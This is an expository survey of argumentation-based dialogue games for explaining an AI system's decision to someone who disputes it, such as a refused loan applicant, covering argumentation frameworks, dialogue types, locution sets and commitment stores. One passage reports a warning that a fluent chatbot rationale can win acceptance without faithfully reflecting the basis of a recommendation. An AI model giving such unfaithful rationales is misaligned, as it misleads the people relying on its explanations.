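# Argumentation-based dialogue games for explaining an AI system's decision to a person who disagrees

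## Explaining a decision to someone who disputes it

An argumentation-based dialogue game is an exchange in which two parties take turns giving reasons, questioning them and objecting to them, under fixed rules about who may say what and when. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI outputs understandable, use these games to explain a system's decision to someone who may disagree with it. The person can ask why the system made the decision, hear the supporting reasons, object, and get an answer to the objection. In some designs, a good enough objection changes the decision.

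Suppose a bank's AI system refuses a loan because the applicant's income varied a lot last year. The applicant replies that the variation came from parental leave. The field calls the system the explainer, the applicant the explainee, and the refusal the explanandum, meaning the thing that needs explaining. Both sides accept last year's payslips but disagree about whether they help predict next year's.

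### One-shot explanations

Most methods in explainable AI would give this applicant a single explanation after the decision, with no way to reply. Rago, Li and Toni (2023), in *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges*, call such explanations "static" and include feature attributions and counterfactuals among them.

A feature attribution shows how much each input contributed to the output. For the loan, it might be a ranked list in which income variation counted heavily against the applicant, a short credit history counted slightly against, and low existing debt counted in favour. A counterfactual describes a similar case with a different result. For example, the bank would have accepted the applicant if their income had been steadier.

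The list lets an applicant catch a mistake in the data, such as a month's salary that the bank failed to record. The counterfactual gives someone who accepts the bank's criteria a target for next year. Either can also be a faithful explanation, meaning that the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the decision.

The attribution cannot address the applicant's reply about parental leave, because leave is not among the inputs and running the attribution again returns the same list. The counterfactual does not address it either, because it relies on the bank's reading of the dips in income, which the applicant disputes. The applicant never denied that a steadier income would have changed the result, but argues that these particular dips are a poor sign of unsteadiness. The bank could add a box for parental leave to its form, which would help this applicant, but the next one may have been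 ill, on strike or between contracts, and no designer can list every such circumstance in advance.

Rago and colleagues make a similar point about a film recommender that shows positive and negative evidence for its suggestion. A user may disagree with the role that a piece of evidence plays or with the recommendation itself, and a static explanation doesn't allow for either objection. Similarly, a loan applicant who says "The variation came from parental leave" disputes the bank's reading of the evidence, while one who says "I have savings larger than the loan" disputes the refusal without contesting the point about variation. A system that answers objections has to tell these apart, because the bank must defend its reading of the payslips against the first, but may have to reconsider its decision in response to the second even if it concedes nothing about the payslips.

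None of this establishes that people understand more or judge better after a dialogue. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, expect iterative explanation to be richer and more satisfying than one-shot explanation, but only measuring how people respond can show whether they are right.

### Explaining and arguing

An applicant who asks "why did you refuse me?" may want to know how the refusal came about or a reason to believe it was right. Bex and Walton (2011), in *Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue*, draw this distinction between an explanation, which helps someone understand a claim they already accept, and an argument, which gives someone a reason to accept a claim they doubt.

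Bex and Walton give the example "the Challenger spacecraft exploded because an O-ring failed in a booster rocket". Nobody doubts that Challenger exploded, so the sentence is an explanation. Before the launch, an engineer who expected the O-ring to fail could have used the same causal link in an argument to convince a manager who doubted that anything would go wrong. Because the reasoning would be much the same in both cases, Bex and Walton reject the idea that logical form can distinguish arguments from explanations. Some arguments are causal and some explanations use reasoning from evidence, so one has to look at the conversation to tell them apart.

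They then turn the distinction into rules of play. A player may argue for a claim only if that player accepts it and the other does not, and may explain a claim only if both accept it. Applied to the loan, these rules split what looked like one disagreement into several claims, some to be argued and others explained. Both parties accept that the system refused the loan, so the system can explain the refusal, and arguing that it happened would be pointless. They disagree about whether the applicant is too great a risk, so the system has to argue for that claim. Both accept that the income varied, so the applicant's remark about parental leave counts as an explanation under these rules. The applicant is explaining the variation to the bank, and this explanation undermines the bank's argument.

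A system whose decision is disputed therefore needs to both explain and argue. If it could only explain, it might describe fully and accurately how it reached the refusal without giving the applicant any reason to think the refusal was sound. If it could only argue, its case for refusing might be excellent but rest on grounds that had nothing to do with how it actually reached the decision.

Confusing argument with explanation also leads to mistakes about what counts as a good answer. Bex and Walton borrow a textbook story in which Smith, who needs a credit reference, tells the bank manager that his friend Jones will vouch for him. The manager asks how anyone knows that Jones can be trusted, and Smith assures him that he can. This argument is worthless because each man's word rests on the other's. But an explanation can be circular and still be informative, because some processes in the world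 are circular. In their example, a diabetic's weight gain raises insulin, which increases eating, which adds more weight. An applicant who doubts the bank's risk estimate needs an argument, so they have every right to complain if they are told that the score is low because the risk is high and the risk is high because the score is low.

Sometimes a question's wording doesn't make clear which kind of answer the person wants. In Bex and Walton's system, the parties then move into an examination, a part of the dialogue where the questioner has to say what they meant. This is an advantage of explaining a decision in conversation rather than by letter, since nobody can ask the reader of a letter what they meant.

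People seem to move between explanation and argument when they explain things to one another. Madumal and colleagues coded 398 explanation dialogues from six kinds of source, including press interviews, chatbot conversations and online question sessions. They found that speakers switch from explanation to argument and back, typically when the explainee questions something the explainer has claimed. The data may overstate how often this happens, because 145 of the dialogues came from Supreme Court transcripts, and people go there to argue. The switching itself is less open to doubt, and their model of explanation allows an argument to begin inside an explanation, which resumes when the argument ends.

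### Arguments as a graph

To decide who has the better of such an exchange, a program needs a representation of it. An argument, in this literature, is a claim together with the premises offered for it. One argument attacks another when it conflicts with the other's claim or with one of its premises. Four arguments are enough for the loan:

- **A.** The applicant's income varied a lot last year, and such variation means an unreliable income, so the bank should refuse the loan.
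- **B.** The variation came from parental leave, which is now over, so it does not mean an unreliable income.
- **C.** Nothing in the application mentions any leave, so the bank cannot put the variation down to leave.
- **D.** A letter from the employer gives dates of leave that match the fall in income, so the bank can put the variation down to leave.

Here B attacks A, C attacks B, and D attacks C.

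*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) introduced the standard way to evaluate such a structure. It defines an argumentation framework as a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and attacks is a set of ordered pairs of them. For the loan, AR = {A, B, C, D} and attacks = {(B, A), (C, B), (D, C)}. One can draw this as a graph with the arguments as nodes and the attacks as arrows. The evaluation does not use the content of the arguments, so people or some other program must decide whether B really conflicts with A before the framework is built.

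Three definitions then do the work.

1. A set of arguments S is *conflict-free* if no argument in S attacks another argument in S or itself.
2. An argument is *acceptable with respect to S* if, for every argument that attacks it, some member of S attacks that attacker.
3. A conflict-free set S is *admissible* if every argument in S is acceptable with respect to S.

An admissible set, then, is a position that someone could hold without contradicting themselves and with an answer to every objection in the graph.

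With only A and B, the set {A} is not admissible, because B attacks A and nothing attacks B. The set {B} is admissible, so the applicant has the stronger case. Adding C leaves B attacked and undefended. The set {A, C} is now admissible, because C attacks B, the only attacker of A, and the bank can defend its refusal again. Adding the employer's letter, D, makes {A, C} inadmissible, because D attacks C and neither A nor C attacks D. The set {B, D} is now admissible and no admissible set contains A, so the bank can no longer defend its refusal using these four arguments.

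Dung sums up the principle with an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". Having the last word here means having made an argument that nobody can answer. The same four arguments give the same result in any order, because the admissible sets depend only on the graph. The person who has the last word can still be wrong. If the bank showed that the employer's letter was a forgery, that would be a fifth argument, attacking D, and {A, C} would become defensible again with the new argument added to it.

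The definition also does not always determine which side wins. If the applicant had never mentioned leave and had instead argued that five steady years before last year show a reliable income, that argument and A would attack each other. Each is admissible alone but not together with the other, so both sides could keep defending their positions indefinitely. Dung's example is Richard Nixon, whom one might expect to be a pacifist because he was a Quaker, or not to be one because he was a Republican.

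Dung's frameworks contain only attacks, so the employer's letter enters the graph above as an attack on C. If the applicant had sent it with the first objection, before anyone raised C, it would have had nothing to attack, and the graph could not have shown its purpose. Rago and colleagues use a bipolar argumentation framework, which adds a second kind of arrow for *support*, so the letter can back up B from the start. They also give each argument a starting strength, which makes the structure a weighted argument graph. This suits cases in which several weak considerations favor different outcomes, as is probably true of many lending decisions.

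### What kind of conversation it is

The graph records who has answered whom, but not what the two parties are trying to achieve, and the rules they need depend on that goal. The usual classification comes from the philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, who in 1995 sorted dialogues by their starting situation and their goal. *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity* (Walton and Macagno, 2007) reproduces the scheme. Four of its six types matter for a disputed decision.

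| Type of dialogue | Starting situation | Main goal | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | One party lacks knowledge that the other may have | Spread knowledge and reveal positions | The applicant wants to know which facts led to the refusal |
| Inquiry | Nobody knows the answer | Growth of knowledge, and agreement | Neither side knows whether borrowers just back from leave miss more payments |
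| Persuasion | The parties hold conflicting views | Resolve the conflict by verbal means | The bank's system holds that the income is unreliable, and the applicant holds that it is not |
| Deliberation | Something has to be done | Reach a decision | Someone must let the refusal stand, reverse it, or pass the file to a loan officer |

The type of dialogue affects what a party may do. In an inquiry, participants generally may not retract what they have established, and the inquiry succeeds only if everyone agrees at the end. Deliberation is less strict, since an authority can decide without general agreement. A bank is in roughly this position because it can hear an applicant out, remain unconvinced and refuse. A dialogue game may give the applicant a fair hearing, but classifying the dialogue does not by itself give the applicant any power over the result.

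Real conversations pass through several of these types. The loan case would probably begin with information-seeking, turn into persuasion when the applicant mentions the leave, and end in deliberation. Walton and Macagno call such a shift licit when the new dialogue helps the earlier one progress. In their example, a contractor who wants to lay shallow foundations for a house tells the owner that he gave way on the roof, so the owner should give way on the foundations. A sensible owner would ask what depth will hold the building up, and the negotiation would pause while they found out. A bank that responded to the point about parental leave by offering half the loan at a higher rate would be making the contractor's mistake. The applicant might be glad of the offer, but it wouldn't answer whether the leave should count.

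Designers disagree about how to build these shifts into a system. Madumal and colleagues keep explanation and argument as separate dialogues, one nested in the other. Castagna, McBurney and Parsons (2024), in *Explanation–Question–Response dialogue*, combine information-seeking, information-giving and persuasion in one protocol, so that neither party needs an extra mechanism for switching between them. They do this for simplicity, which is a decent reason if the explainee is a member of the public who has never seen a protocol.

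### Where the idea came from

The formal study of such games goes back to the logician Charles Hamblin, who published on them in 1970 and 1971. In the system that Bex and Walton describe, two players take turns, and a public record lists each player's commitments. When one player asks "Why A?", the other has only a few legal replies, such as giving up the commitment to A, or stating some B together with "if B then A". Walton (2004) points out in *A new dialectical theory of explanation* that Hamblin knew people also ask "why?" when they want an explanation. But in the formal game a why-question can only request an argument, and for decades the systems derived from it dealt only with argument.

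Explanation entered the field separately, through expert systems, which were programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. The simplest way for such a program to explain a conclusion was to print the chain of rules that had led to it, which Walton calls a trace explanation. An expert system at a bank might have shown that variation above some threshold implies unstable income, and that unstable income implies refusal. A specialist could check the chain, but someone who didn't share the system's knowledge might get little from it.

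By the early 1990s several researchers had concluded that explanation had to be interactive. In *Generating Interactive Explanations*, Cawsey (1991) observed that some material is too complex to present in one piece. Cawsey's program adjusted an explanation while giving it, let the user interrupt, and then resumed. In *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, Moore and Paris (1991) described what a good explanation component should offer and stressed that it needs a model of the user. These systems were designed for users who had not understood something, whereas the applicant on parental leave understands the decision but disputes it.

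Walton brought the two lines together. In the 2004 paper he defines a successful explanation as a transfer of understanding from one party in a dialogue to the other. He was arguing against a long-established view in the philosophy of science, associated with Carl Hempel, that explaining an event means deriving it from general laws and that "understanding" is too subjective a notion for logic. Walton replies that two people who share ordinary knowledge of how things go can still have different gaps in it, which a dialogue can locate. His example is an office worker who knows photocopiers in general but needs a colleague to show him the peculiarities of a particular one. Walton admits that the account is a research programme and that nobody yet has a precise model of understanding. He developed it further in *Dialogical models of explanation* (2007). The version in *A dialogue system specification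 for explanation* (Walton 2011) includes a test of success, in which the parties shift into an examination dialogue to probe whether the explainee has really understood.

In the photocopier case, the colleague has the understanding and the worker lacks it, whereas in the loan case each party knows something the other needs. Arioua and Croitoru moved towards such cases in *Formalizing Explanatory Dialogues* (2015), which put Walton's system into a formal framework and extended it so that an explainee could challenge an explanation as well as ask for one. Madumal and colleagues have a different worry, that models of this kind were based on idealised conversations and mostly not checked against real ones.

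Interest widened after Tim Miller, a co-author of the Madumal study, published a 2019 review of social science research on explanation. Miller distinguishes a cognitive process, in which the explainer works out the causes of an event and selects some of them, from a social process, in which explainer and explainee interact until the explainee knows enough. Much explainable AI research had focused on the cognitive process. Research on the social process continues. In the dissertation *What do you base that conclusion on?*, Berman (2026) looks to human dialogue for strategies that AI systems could use.

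Language models have since made it easy to build a system that replies to objections. The bank could put a chatbot in front of its lending model, and it would respond fluently to the point about parental leave. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, warn that a fluent rationale can make people more willing to accept a recommendation even if it doesn't faithfully identify what the recommendation was based on. They want users to be able to find the assumptions behind a conclusion, challenge them, and see how the challenge changes the conclusion. They also object to running every disagreement as a fixed number of debate rounds, because uncertainty about a fact calls for inquiry, competing proposals call for deliberation, and conflicting interests may call for negotiation.

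## The moves each side can make

A dialogue game allows only a few types of utterance, called locutions. A move is one party's use of a locution with specific content. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) represents a move as ⟨x, l(γ)⟩, where x is the party, l is the locution and γ is a logical formula for the content. When the applicant asks why the bank should refuse the loan, the move is ⟨applicant, query(refuse)⟩. A person who disagrees with the decision can raise an objection only if it fits one of the game's locutions.

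An applicant can ask for a reason ("Why did you refuse me?"), and the bank can reply with a supporting argument ("Your income varied a lot last year, which makes it unreliable"). The applicant can then ask for clarification ("What do you mean by 'varied a lot'?") or make a counterargument ("The variation came from parental leave, which is over"). A system that confused a request for clarification with a request for a reason would defend the refusal to someone who only wanted to know the threshold.

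Conceding, acknowledging and withdrawing are easier to confuse. The bank concedes when it accepts a claim the applicant has made, as in "We accept that leave caused the dips". It acknowledges when it shows that it has understood the claim without saying whether it agrees, as in "We understand that you put the dips down to leave". It withdraws when it drops an argument of its own, as in "We no longer rely on the variation in your income". The bank can concede that leave caused the dips and still insist that the applicant could take more leave next year. It can also withdraw the point about variation without conceding anything, because a short credit history seems reason enough to refuse.

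The words alone don't always reveal the locution. Castagna and colleagues give the example of someone in a crowd who says "You're standing on my foot", which is phrased as a statement but is meant as a demand to move. "Why did you refuse me?" can also be a protest. Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, argue that timing, tone, persona and conversational history help determine whether an explanation works. A list of locutions leaves out these factors. The paper is a position paper built on three scenarios, so it doesn't measure how much they matter.

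### A move set taken from real conversations

Designers can choose locutions by reasoning about what a good explanation needs or by observing what people do. Madumal and colleagues took the second approach, analysing 398 dialogues with grounded theory, a method in which researchers label the data first and then build a theory from the labels. They tagged each stretch of text by hand as a why-question, an explanation, a counterargument and so on, then grouped the tags and derived a model from the groups. The 17 tags fell into five groups: the boundaries of a dialogue, questions, explanations, arguments, and return questions, in which either side asks something back.

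The six types of dialogue differ in who talks to whom. Besides the 145 Supreme Court dialogues, 118 came from journalists' interviews, which the researchers split by whether the questioner or the answerer stayed the same throughout. Another 50 came from public question sessions on Reddit. A chatbot explained something to a person in 68 dialogues, and a person explained something to a chatbot in 17. Dialogues of all six types typically contained several what-questions, explanations and acknowledgements.

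In the resulting model, the parties to an explanation dialogue can explain, explain further, affirm, or ask a return question. In an argument dialogue, they can make a counterargument, affirm an argument, or explain further. Separate control moves open and close each kind of dialogue, and one explanation can contain many arguments. In the loan example, the bank would explain that the income varied too much, and the applicant would open an argument by bringing up parental leave. The bank might counter that the application mentions no leave, or affirm the point. Once the argument closed, the applicant could ask about something else, such as the credit history.

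Madumal and colleagues defined no rules for commitments, because commitments can't be seen in a transcript, and their model has no locution for withdrawing a claim. It also lacks the examination Walton describes, in which the parties test whether the explainee has understood. The model instead treats affirmation as understanding, so an applicant who says "okay" just to end the phone call counts as having understood.

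To test the model, the researchers had people play the computer version of *Ticket to Ride*, a game in which two players build railway routes between cities and can block each other. A program tracked the opponent's eye movements and actions and predicted where the opponent would build next. The player received these predictions, with explanations, in a chat window and could question or dispute them. Players believed they were chatting with the program, but a hidden researcher was turning its predictions into sentences. This "Wizard of Oz" design let the team test the dialogue without first building software that could hold one. Fourteen people aged 23 to 31, all from one university, produced 101 dialogues, of which 96 fitted the model.

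The other five failed because moves overlapped. The model requires an explanation or an acknowledgement to close a question before an argument can start, but in the published example an argument immediately follows a follow-up question. People often talk this way. An applicant might say, "Is that about last spring? Because I was on leave then." Madumal and colleagues propose to allow parallel moves in a later version.

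The figure of 96 out of 101 somewhat overstates how well the model fits. The hidden researcher followed the model's rules, so only the players' half of each conversation could fail to fit. The study also didn't check whether a different set of locutions would have fitted just as well. And the model counts a disagreement as opening an argument even when the player gives no reason. In the worked example, the agent predicts that the opponent will build from Pittsburgh to Houston, the player answers "No. He is going to El Paso", and the agent agrees. A bank would need to distinguish "No, my income is fine" from an objection that gives a reason.

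In the coded data, people argued with other people, except in the Reddit sessions, but hardly at all with chatbots. Chatbots of that period probably seldom took a position worth disputing, so the transcripts don't show whether people were reluctant to argue with machines or had little opportunity. If they were reluctant, a designer who adds locutions for arguing is wasting effort. But the player who brought up El Paso contradicted the agent despite believing it was a program, and someone who has just been refused a loan has more reason to do so.

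### Asking for another explanation

Stepin, Budzynska and colleagues (2024), in *Information-seeking dialogue for explainable artificial intelligence*, base their game on what rule-based classifiers can answer. These programs sort cases into classes by readable if-then rules. They can turn the rule they applied into a sentence, and so can answer questions about it.

A companion paper, Stepin, Catala and Alonso-Moral, in *A Proof of Concept on Dialogue Games for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates the game with a refused loan. The client earns 1,250 euros a month. Asked for a reason, the system can reply that the income is too low, or more exactly that it lies between 1,200 and 1,500 euros. Four kinds of request are open to the client:

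- **Explanation.** The client can ask why the bank refused, or what would have led it to accept. The answer to the latter is a counterfactual: the bank would have approved the loan if the income had been between 2,000 and 3,000 euros and the client had had fewer than two active loans.
- **Clarification.** The client can ask what a term means, such as "monthly income".
- **Detail.** The client can ask for the numbers behind a vague word, such as how low "too low" is.
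- **Alternative.** The client can turn down an explanation, factual or counterfactual, and ask for another.

A person can request an alternative if the first explanation doesn't help, which a one-shot explanation doesn't allow. The system ranks all the explanations it can generate, for instance by how small a change each counterfactual requires, and offers the top one first, but its ranking may not match what the person finds useful. A client who has no prospect of a higher salary may learn more from a counterfactual about paying off an existing loan, even if it ranks third. Users in the 2024 study often asked for alternatives.

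The same request is also the main way to express disagreement, but it works badly for this. Its template lets the user say that they do not agree, or are not satisfied or convinced, and then asks for another explanation. The system answers all three complaints with the next item on the list. If the applicant on parental leave used it, the bank's system might move on from income variation to credit history without any information about what was wrong with the first point. The applicant could also reject the decision outright, but the game would then end with the system's line "Sorry about my poor explanatory capacities. Bye!", and the refusal would stand.

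Stepin and colleagues justify the restriction by arguing that nobody can call the data behind a prediction invalid, so a user can only attack the explanation that connects the data to the prediction. This is reasonable for a measured quantity like the bitterness of a beer, one of their test cases. It is much less reasonable when a bank has failed to record a month's salary, and it doesn't help an applicant who accepts every figure but knows something the figures leave out.

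### Writing the game as a grammar

They also set out the game as a context-free grammar, a device that linguists and programmers use to define which sequences count as well formed. Each rule allows one symbol to turn into a sequence of other symbols, and one keeps applying rules until only actual sentences remain. The main rules, with the brackets slightly simplified, are these:

```
DIALOGUE         → CLAIM EXPLANATION TERMINATION
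EXPLANATION      → FACT-EXPLANATION (CF-EXPLANATION)* | ε
FACT-EXPLANATION → WHY-EXPLAIN (EXPLAIN-F | NO-EXPLAIN-F)
TERMINATION      → ACCEPT-U ACCEPT-S | REJECT-U REJECT-S
```

The vertical bar means "or", the star means "zero or more times", and ε means "nothing". A dialogue consists of a claim by the system, an optional explanation and an ending. The explanation starts with a factual part, in which the user asks why and the system either explains or says that it can't. Any number of counterfactual parts may follow. In the ending, the user accepts or rejects the claim and the system says goodbye.

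Further rules specify the wording. The rule for a single reason is "FEATURE is VALUE", which for the loan might produce "income variation is high". Rules like this apply to any dataset, while a separate group lists the features, values and classes of a particular one, so a bank could keep the general rules and replace the beer styles with its own vocabulary. With the complete grammar, a program can generate any legal dialogue and check whether the dialogue in a transcript was legal.

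The grammar also restricts what a user can say. The user's sentences can only be requests, acceptances or rejections, and their open slots take only the names of classes, features and terms that the system already has. An applicant therefore cannot say "The variation came from parental leave". Developers could add a rule for objections, since the grammar is modular and its designers expect others to extend it. But the slot for the applicant's reason would have to accept words that aren't in the bank's data, and the system would then need a reply. A decision tree trained on income and credit history contains no information about leave to use in that reply.

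### Critical questions

Argumentation theorists sort everyday arguments into patterns, called argument schemes, and list the standard challenges to each, called critical questions. These questions can help a person who senses that something is wrong with an argument but can't say what. Walton did much of this work. In *Argument Schemes and Dialogue Protocols*, McBurney and Parsons say it has strongly influenced AI, particularly the design of programs that argue with one another.

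The bank's case against the applicant is what Walton calls an argument from sign, in which one thing indicates another, as smoke indicates fire. Its critical questions include how strongly the sign is correlated with what it is supposed to indicate, and whether something else would explain the sign better. An applicant who saw the second question on the screen would know to offer parental leave as the other explanation.

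*Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning* (Mahesar and Parsons, 2021) presents a game in which the user can only ask critical questions. The explainer is a planner, a program that works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. In the paper's example, block A is on B, B is on C, and C is on the table. The goal is to have C on A, with A and B on the table. The plan is to take A off B, take B off C, and put C on A.

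The user can ask whether the plan can be a solution, whether a given action is possible, whether a given state can come about, and whether the plan can achieve a given goal. The planner has one argument scheme for answering each of these four questions. In the sample dialogue, the user first asks whether the plan can be a solution. The planner responds by summarizing the three actions and the state after each, and notes that the goals hold in the last state. The user then asks whether it is possible to take A off B. The planner answers that this action requires A to be on B with nothing on top of A, and that both conditions hold at the start. The user could then ask how that state comes about but has no further questions, so the dialogue ends and the explanation counts as acceptable.

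Mahesar and Parsons treat the exchange as an argumentation framework in which each question attacks one of the planner's arguments and each answer attacks the question. They prove that if the plan is valid, the planner can answer every question the user can ask. The further conclusion that the user will be satisfied depends on assuming that the user accepts whatever arguments the framework supports and believes only facts that are in the planning model.

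The assumption about facts excludes anyone who disagrees for a reason of their own. If a user knows that someone has glued B to C and asks whether B can be taken off C, the planner will answer yes, because its model contains nothing about glue. The user has no move for adding that fact. Users also cannot argue that a different plan would be better, because all four questions are about whether something is possible. A bank that offered questions of this kind could show an applicant who never doubted it that the bank's rules lead from these payslips to a refusal.

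Stepin and colleagues suggest six broader critical questions for a future version of their game, based on comments from participants. A user could ask whether the prediction is correct, how accurate the system is, how its makers calculated that accuracy, what data justify a label such as "high", whether the system applies the label consistently, and whether its definitions come from a credible source. "What justifies calling my income variation high?" is a good question for the applicant to ask, but the system can answer only from the data it has, and only the applicant knows about the leave. A critical question helps such a person if they can attach their own reason to it, which turns it into a counterargument.

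### What each set leaves out

Vasileiou and colleagues' framework, DR-Arg, has four locutions: query, support, refute and understand. Only the explainee may query and only the explainer may support, but both may refute or say that they understand. The applicant can therefore ask for the bank's argument and refute it by bringing up the leave. Each locution also has preconditions, which are covered with the rules of play. Vasileiou and colleagues chose "understand" over "agree" because the explainee is meant to see the decision from the explainer's side but may still think it is wrong.

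In EQR, a protocol that Castagna and colleagues designed to avoid switching between dialogue types, a party can state, ask about or deny something. It can also respond to the other side by conceding or rejecting, and five more moves handle entering, leaving and taking turns. In their example, the explainer predicts rain because it is windy and dark clouds are coming. The explainee asks how that can be when it is sunny and not very windy. The explainer replies that the forecast came from Channel 717, and the explainee denies that Channel 717 is reliable.

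| Move set | Locutions | What a person who disagrees cannot say |
|---|---|---|
| Bex and Walton | Ask why, argue, explain, withdraw a commitment; a separate examination evaluates the explanation | An argument for a possibility that the speaker does not yet accept |
| Madumal and colleagues | Explain, explain further, affirm, ask back; in the nested argument, counter, affirm, explain further | An objection while an earlier question is still open; "I take that back" |
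| Stepin and colleagues | Person: ask why, why not, for a definition, for detail, for an alternative; accept; reject. System: claim, answer, or say that it has no answer | Any reason for disagreeing |
| Vasileiou and colleagues (DR-Arg) | Person: query. System: support. Both: refute, understand | "I understand, and I still disagree" |
| Castagna and colleagues (EQR) | State, ask, deny, concede, reject, and five for managing turns | A statement that neither answers a question nor attacks anything |

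The objection "The variation came from parental leave" can be expressed in every set of locutions in the table except that of Stepin and colleagues. That game has the most locutions of the five, eight for the user and fifteen for the system, while DR-Arg has four and can easily express the objection. So a longer list doesn't by itself let the person say more. The person needs a locution that accepts content the system didn't supply. The advantage of omitting one is that the system of Stepin and colleagues can recognise everything its users can ask, and can at least tell them when it has no answer. A game with an open "refute" has to interpret whatever the applicant enters, and in DR-Arg a person or program must first translate the applicant's sentence into logic.

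If the applicant still disagrees after hearing the bank's explanation, EQR lets them record this with "reject". In DR-Arg, the applicant can only say "understand", as would an applicant who was fully convinced, so the transcript doesn't distinguish the two. The bank's moves in DR-Arg are "support", "refute" and "understand", so if the applicant makes a good point about leave, the bank can say that it understands the point but can't concede it. EQR has "concede", but uses it for accepting an objection, accepting an answer and admitting that one doesn't know, which a bank would want to distinguish.

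Both games limit when the applicant can produce the employer's letter. The applicant can produce it once the bank has objected that the application mentions no leave, but has no move for adding it before the bank replies, as further backing for the first objection. In DR-Arg only the explainer can use "support", and in EQR an explainee may state something only in answer to a question. Castagna and colleagues say that the explainee is there to understand the explainer's rationale, not to put forward its own view. They also assume that the parties agree beforehand on the state of the world, which is hard to reconcile with an example in which the parties disagree about the wind.

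Whether the system can ask questions matters too. In EQR and in the model of Madumal and colleagues, the bank could ask "Was there a reason why your income fell in those months?" and learn about the leave from an applicant who hadn't realised it was relevant. In DR-Arg, only the explainee can use "query". Stepin and colleagues do not let their system ask anything either, but they recommend that a later version should, mainly to find out which explanations a user prefers.

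An applicant can ask questions, object and, in some of these games, win a concession, but none of the five sets of moves includes a request to change the decision.

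## The record of what each side is committed to

If the bank admits that parental leave caused the dips in income, the applicant will want to hold it to that for the rest of the conversation. Dialogue games record such admissions in a commitment store, a public list of the statements that a party has put forward or accepted. Each party usually has its own store, and a move can add statements to it, remove statements from it, or leave it unchanged.

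The idea of commitment comes from Hamblin. Walton and Johnson (2011), in *Special Issue on Charles Hamblin*, explain that leading philosophers of the time pictured reasoning as a single agent updating private beliefs. A commitment in Hamblin's sense is a statement that someone has gone on record as accepting, whether or not they believe it. Walton asks whether commitment is a state of mind or something that others infer from what a speaker says and does. Hamblin took the second view and described a speaker's commitments as a kind of "persona" of their beliefs.

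A record of commitments suits a conversation between a person and a machine. The applicant can object to what the bank's system said without first settling whether it believes anything, and the system doesn't have to guess what the applicant privately thinks. Anyone with a transcript can also check whether each move was legal, because the rules don't depend on the players' beliefs. Modgil, in *Towards a General Framework for Dialogues that Accommodate Reasoning About Preferences*, uses the term "public semantics" for a protocol whose conditions for legal moves never refer to those beliefs.

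Walton and Krabbe had a broader notion of commitment, as commitment to a course of action. They treat commitment to a statement as a special case, as Yamada (2012) explains in *Dynamic Logic of Propositional Commitments*. Suppose the bank asserts that variation means an unreliable income. Hamblin would add that sentence to the bank's list, whereas Walton and Krabbe would say the bank has committed itself to some future conduct, such as giving reasons for the sentence when the applicant asks. Their account also covers a promise to look at the file again by Friday, which is hard to fit into a list of statements to defend.

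### Updating the stores

Amgoud, Bodenstaff and colleagues (2006), in *Final review and report on formal argumentation system*, give update rules that they consider uncontroversial. Let C be the speaker's store before the move, and let prem(A) and conc(A) be the premises and the conclusion of an argument A.

| Move | Speaker's store after the move |
|---|---|
| Assert φ | C ∪ {φ} |
| Challenge φ ("Why φ?") | C |
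| Concede φ | C ∪ {φ} |
| Retract φ | C − {φ} |
| Put forward argument A | C ∪ prem(A) ∪ {conc(A)} |

The listener's store doesn't change. An argument's premises go into the speaker's store along with its conclusion, so the bank can't give a reason and later deny relying on it. The rules don't cover plain requests for information. In Castagna and colleagues' EQR protocol, asking a question doesn't commit the asker to anything, but the other party must answer or admit that they don't know.

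To run the loan dispute through these rules, it helps to have short names for five statements:

- *refuse*: the bank should refuse the loan
- *varied*: the applicant's income varied a lot last year
- *sign*: such variation means an unreliable income
- *leave*: the variation came from parental leave, which is now over
- *letter*: the employer's letter gives dates of leave that match the fall in income

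In this version, the bank asks for evidence of the leave instead of objecting that the application doesn't mention any. Either party may retract a statement at any point.

| | Move | Bank's store | Applicant's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bank asserts *refuse* | *refuse* | empty |
| 2 | Applicant challenges *refuse* | *refuse* | empty |
| 3 | Bank argues: *varied* and *sign*, so *refuse* | *refuse*, *varied*, *sign* | empty |
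| 4 | Applicant concedes *varied* | *refuse*, *varied*, *sign* | *varied* |
| 5 | Applicant argues: *leave*, so not *sign* | *refuse*, *varied*, *sign* | *varied*, *leave*, not *sign* |
| 6 | Bank challenges *leave* | *refuse*, *varied*, *sign* | *varied*, *leave*, not *sign* |
| 7 | Applicant argues: *letter*, so *leave* | *refuse*, *varied*, *sign* | *varied*, *leave*, not *sign*, *letter* |
| 8 | Bank retracts *sign* | *refuse*, *varied* | *varied*, *leave*, not *sign*, *letter* |

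After move 5, the bank is committed to *sign* and the applicant to its negation. The record is still consistent, because it lists only who is committed to what. After move 8, the bank still holds that it should refuse, but *varied* doesn't support refusing without *sign*, so the applicant's challenge from move 2 needs a new answer.

### Using the record in an argument

The simplest use of a store is to catch contradictions. In Hamblin's system, a player who is committed to both a statement and its negation must withdraw one of them if the other player demands it. *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (Krabbe, 1999) gives the example of someone who claims never to answer questions. The questioner points out that this was itself an answer, and the speaker retreats to "Well, sometimes". An applicant could similarly challenge a bank that said it treats parental leave as normal employment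 but later counted the leave as a gap.

Amgoud and colleagues consider a stricter rule, under which a move is illegal if it would make the speaker's own store inconsistent. That seems fair for a program, which can check its store before replying, but demanding for someone arguing about their own finances. A slip can also have severe consequences. In Yamada's logic, people are committed to everything that follows from their statements, and everything follows from a contradiction. An applicant who gave two different dates for the end of the leave would therefore be committed to every claim, including the claim that the bank should refuse the loan.

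*Dialethic Dialogue* (1998) describes a less strict system, Girle's DL3. Its commitment stores need not be consistent or contain everything that follows from their contents, and an inconsistency matters only if the other party notices it and demands a resolution. This suits a member of the public better, because they can then correct a wrong date and carry on.

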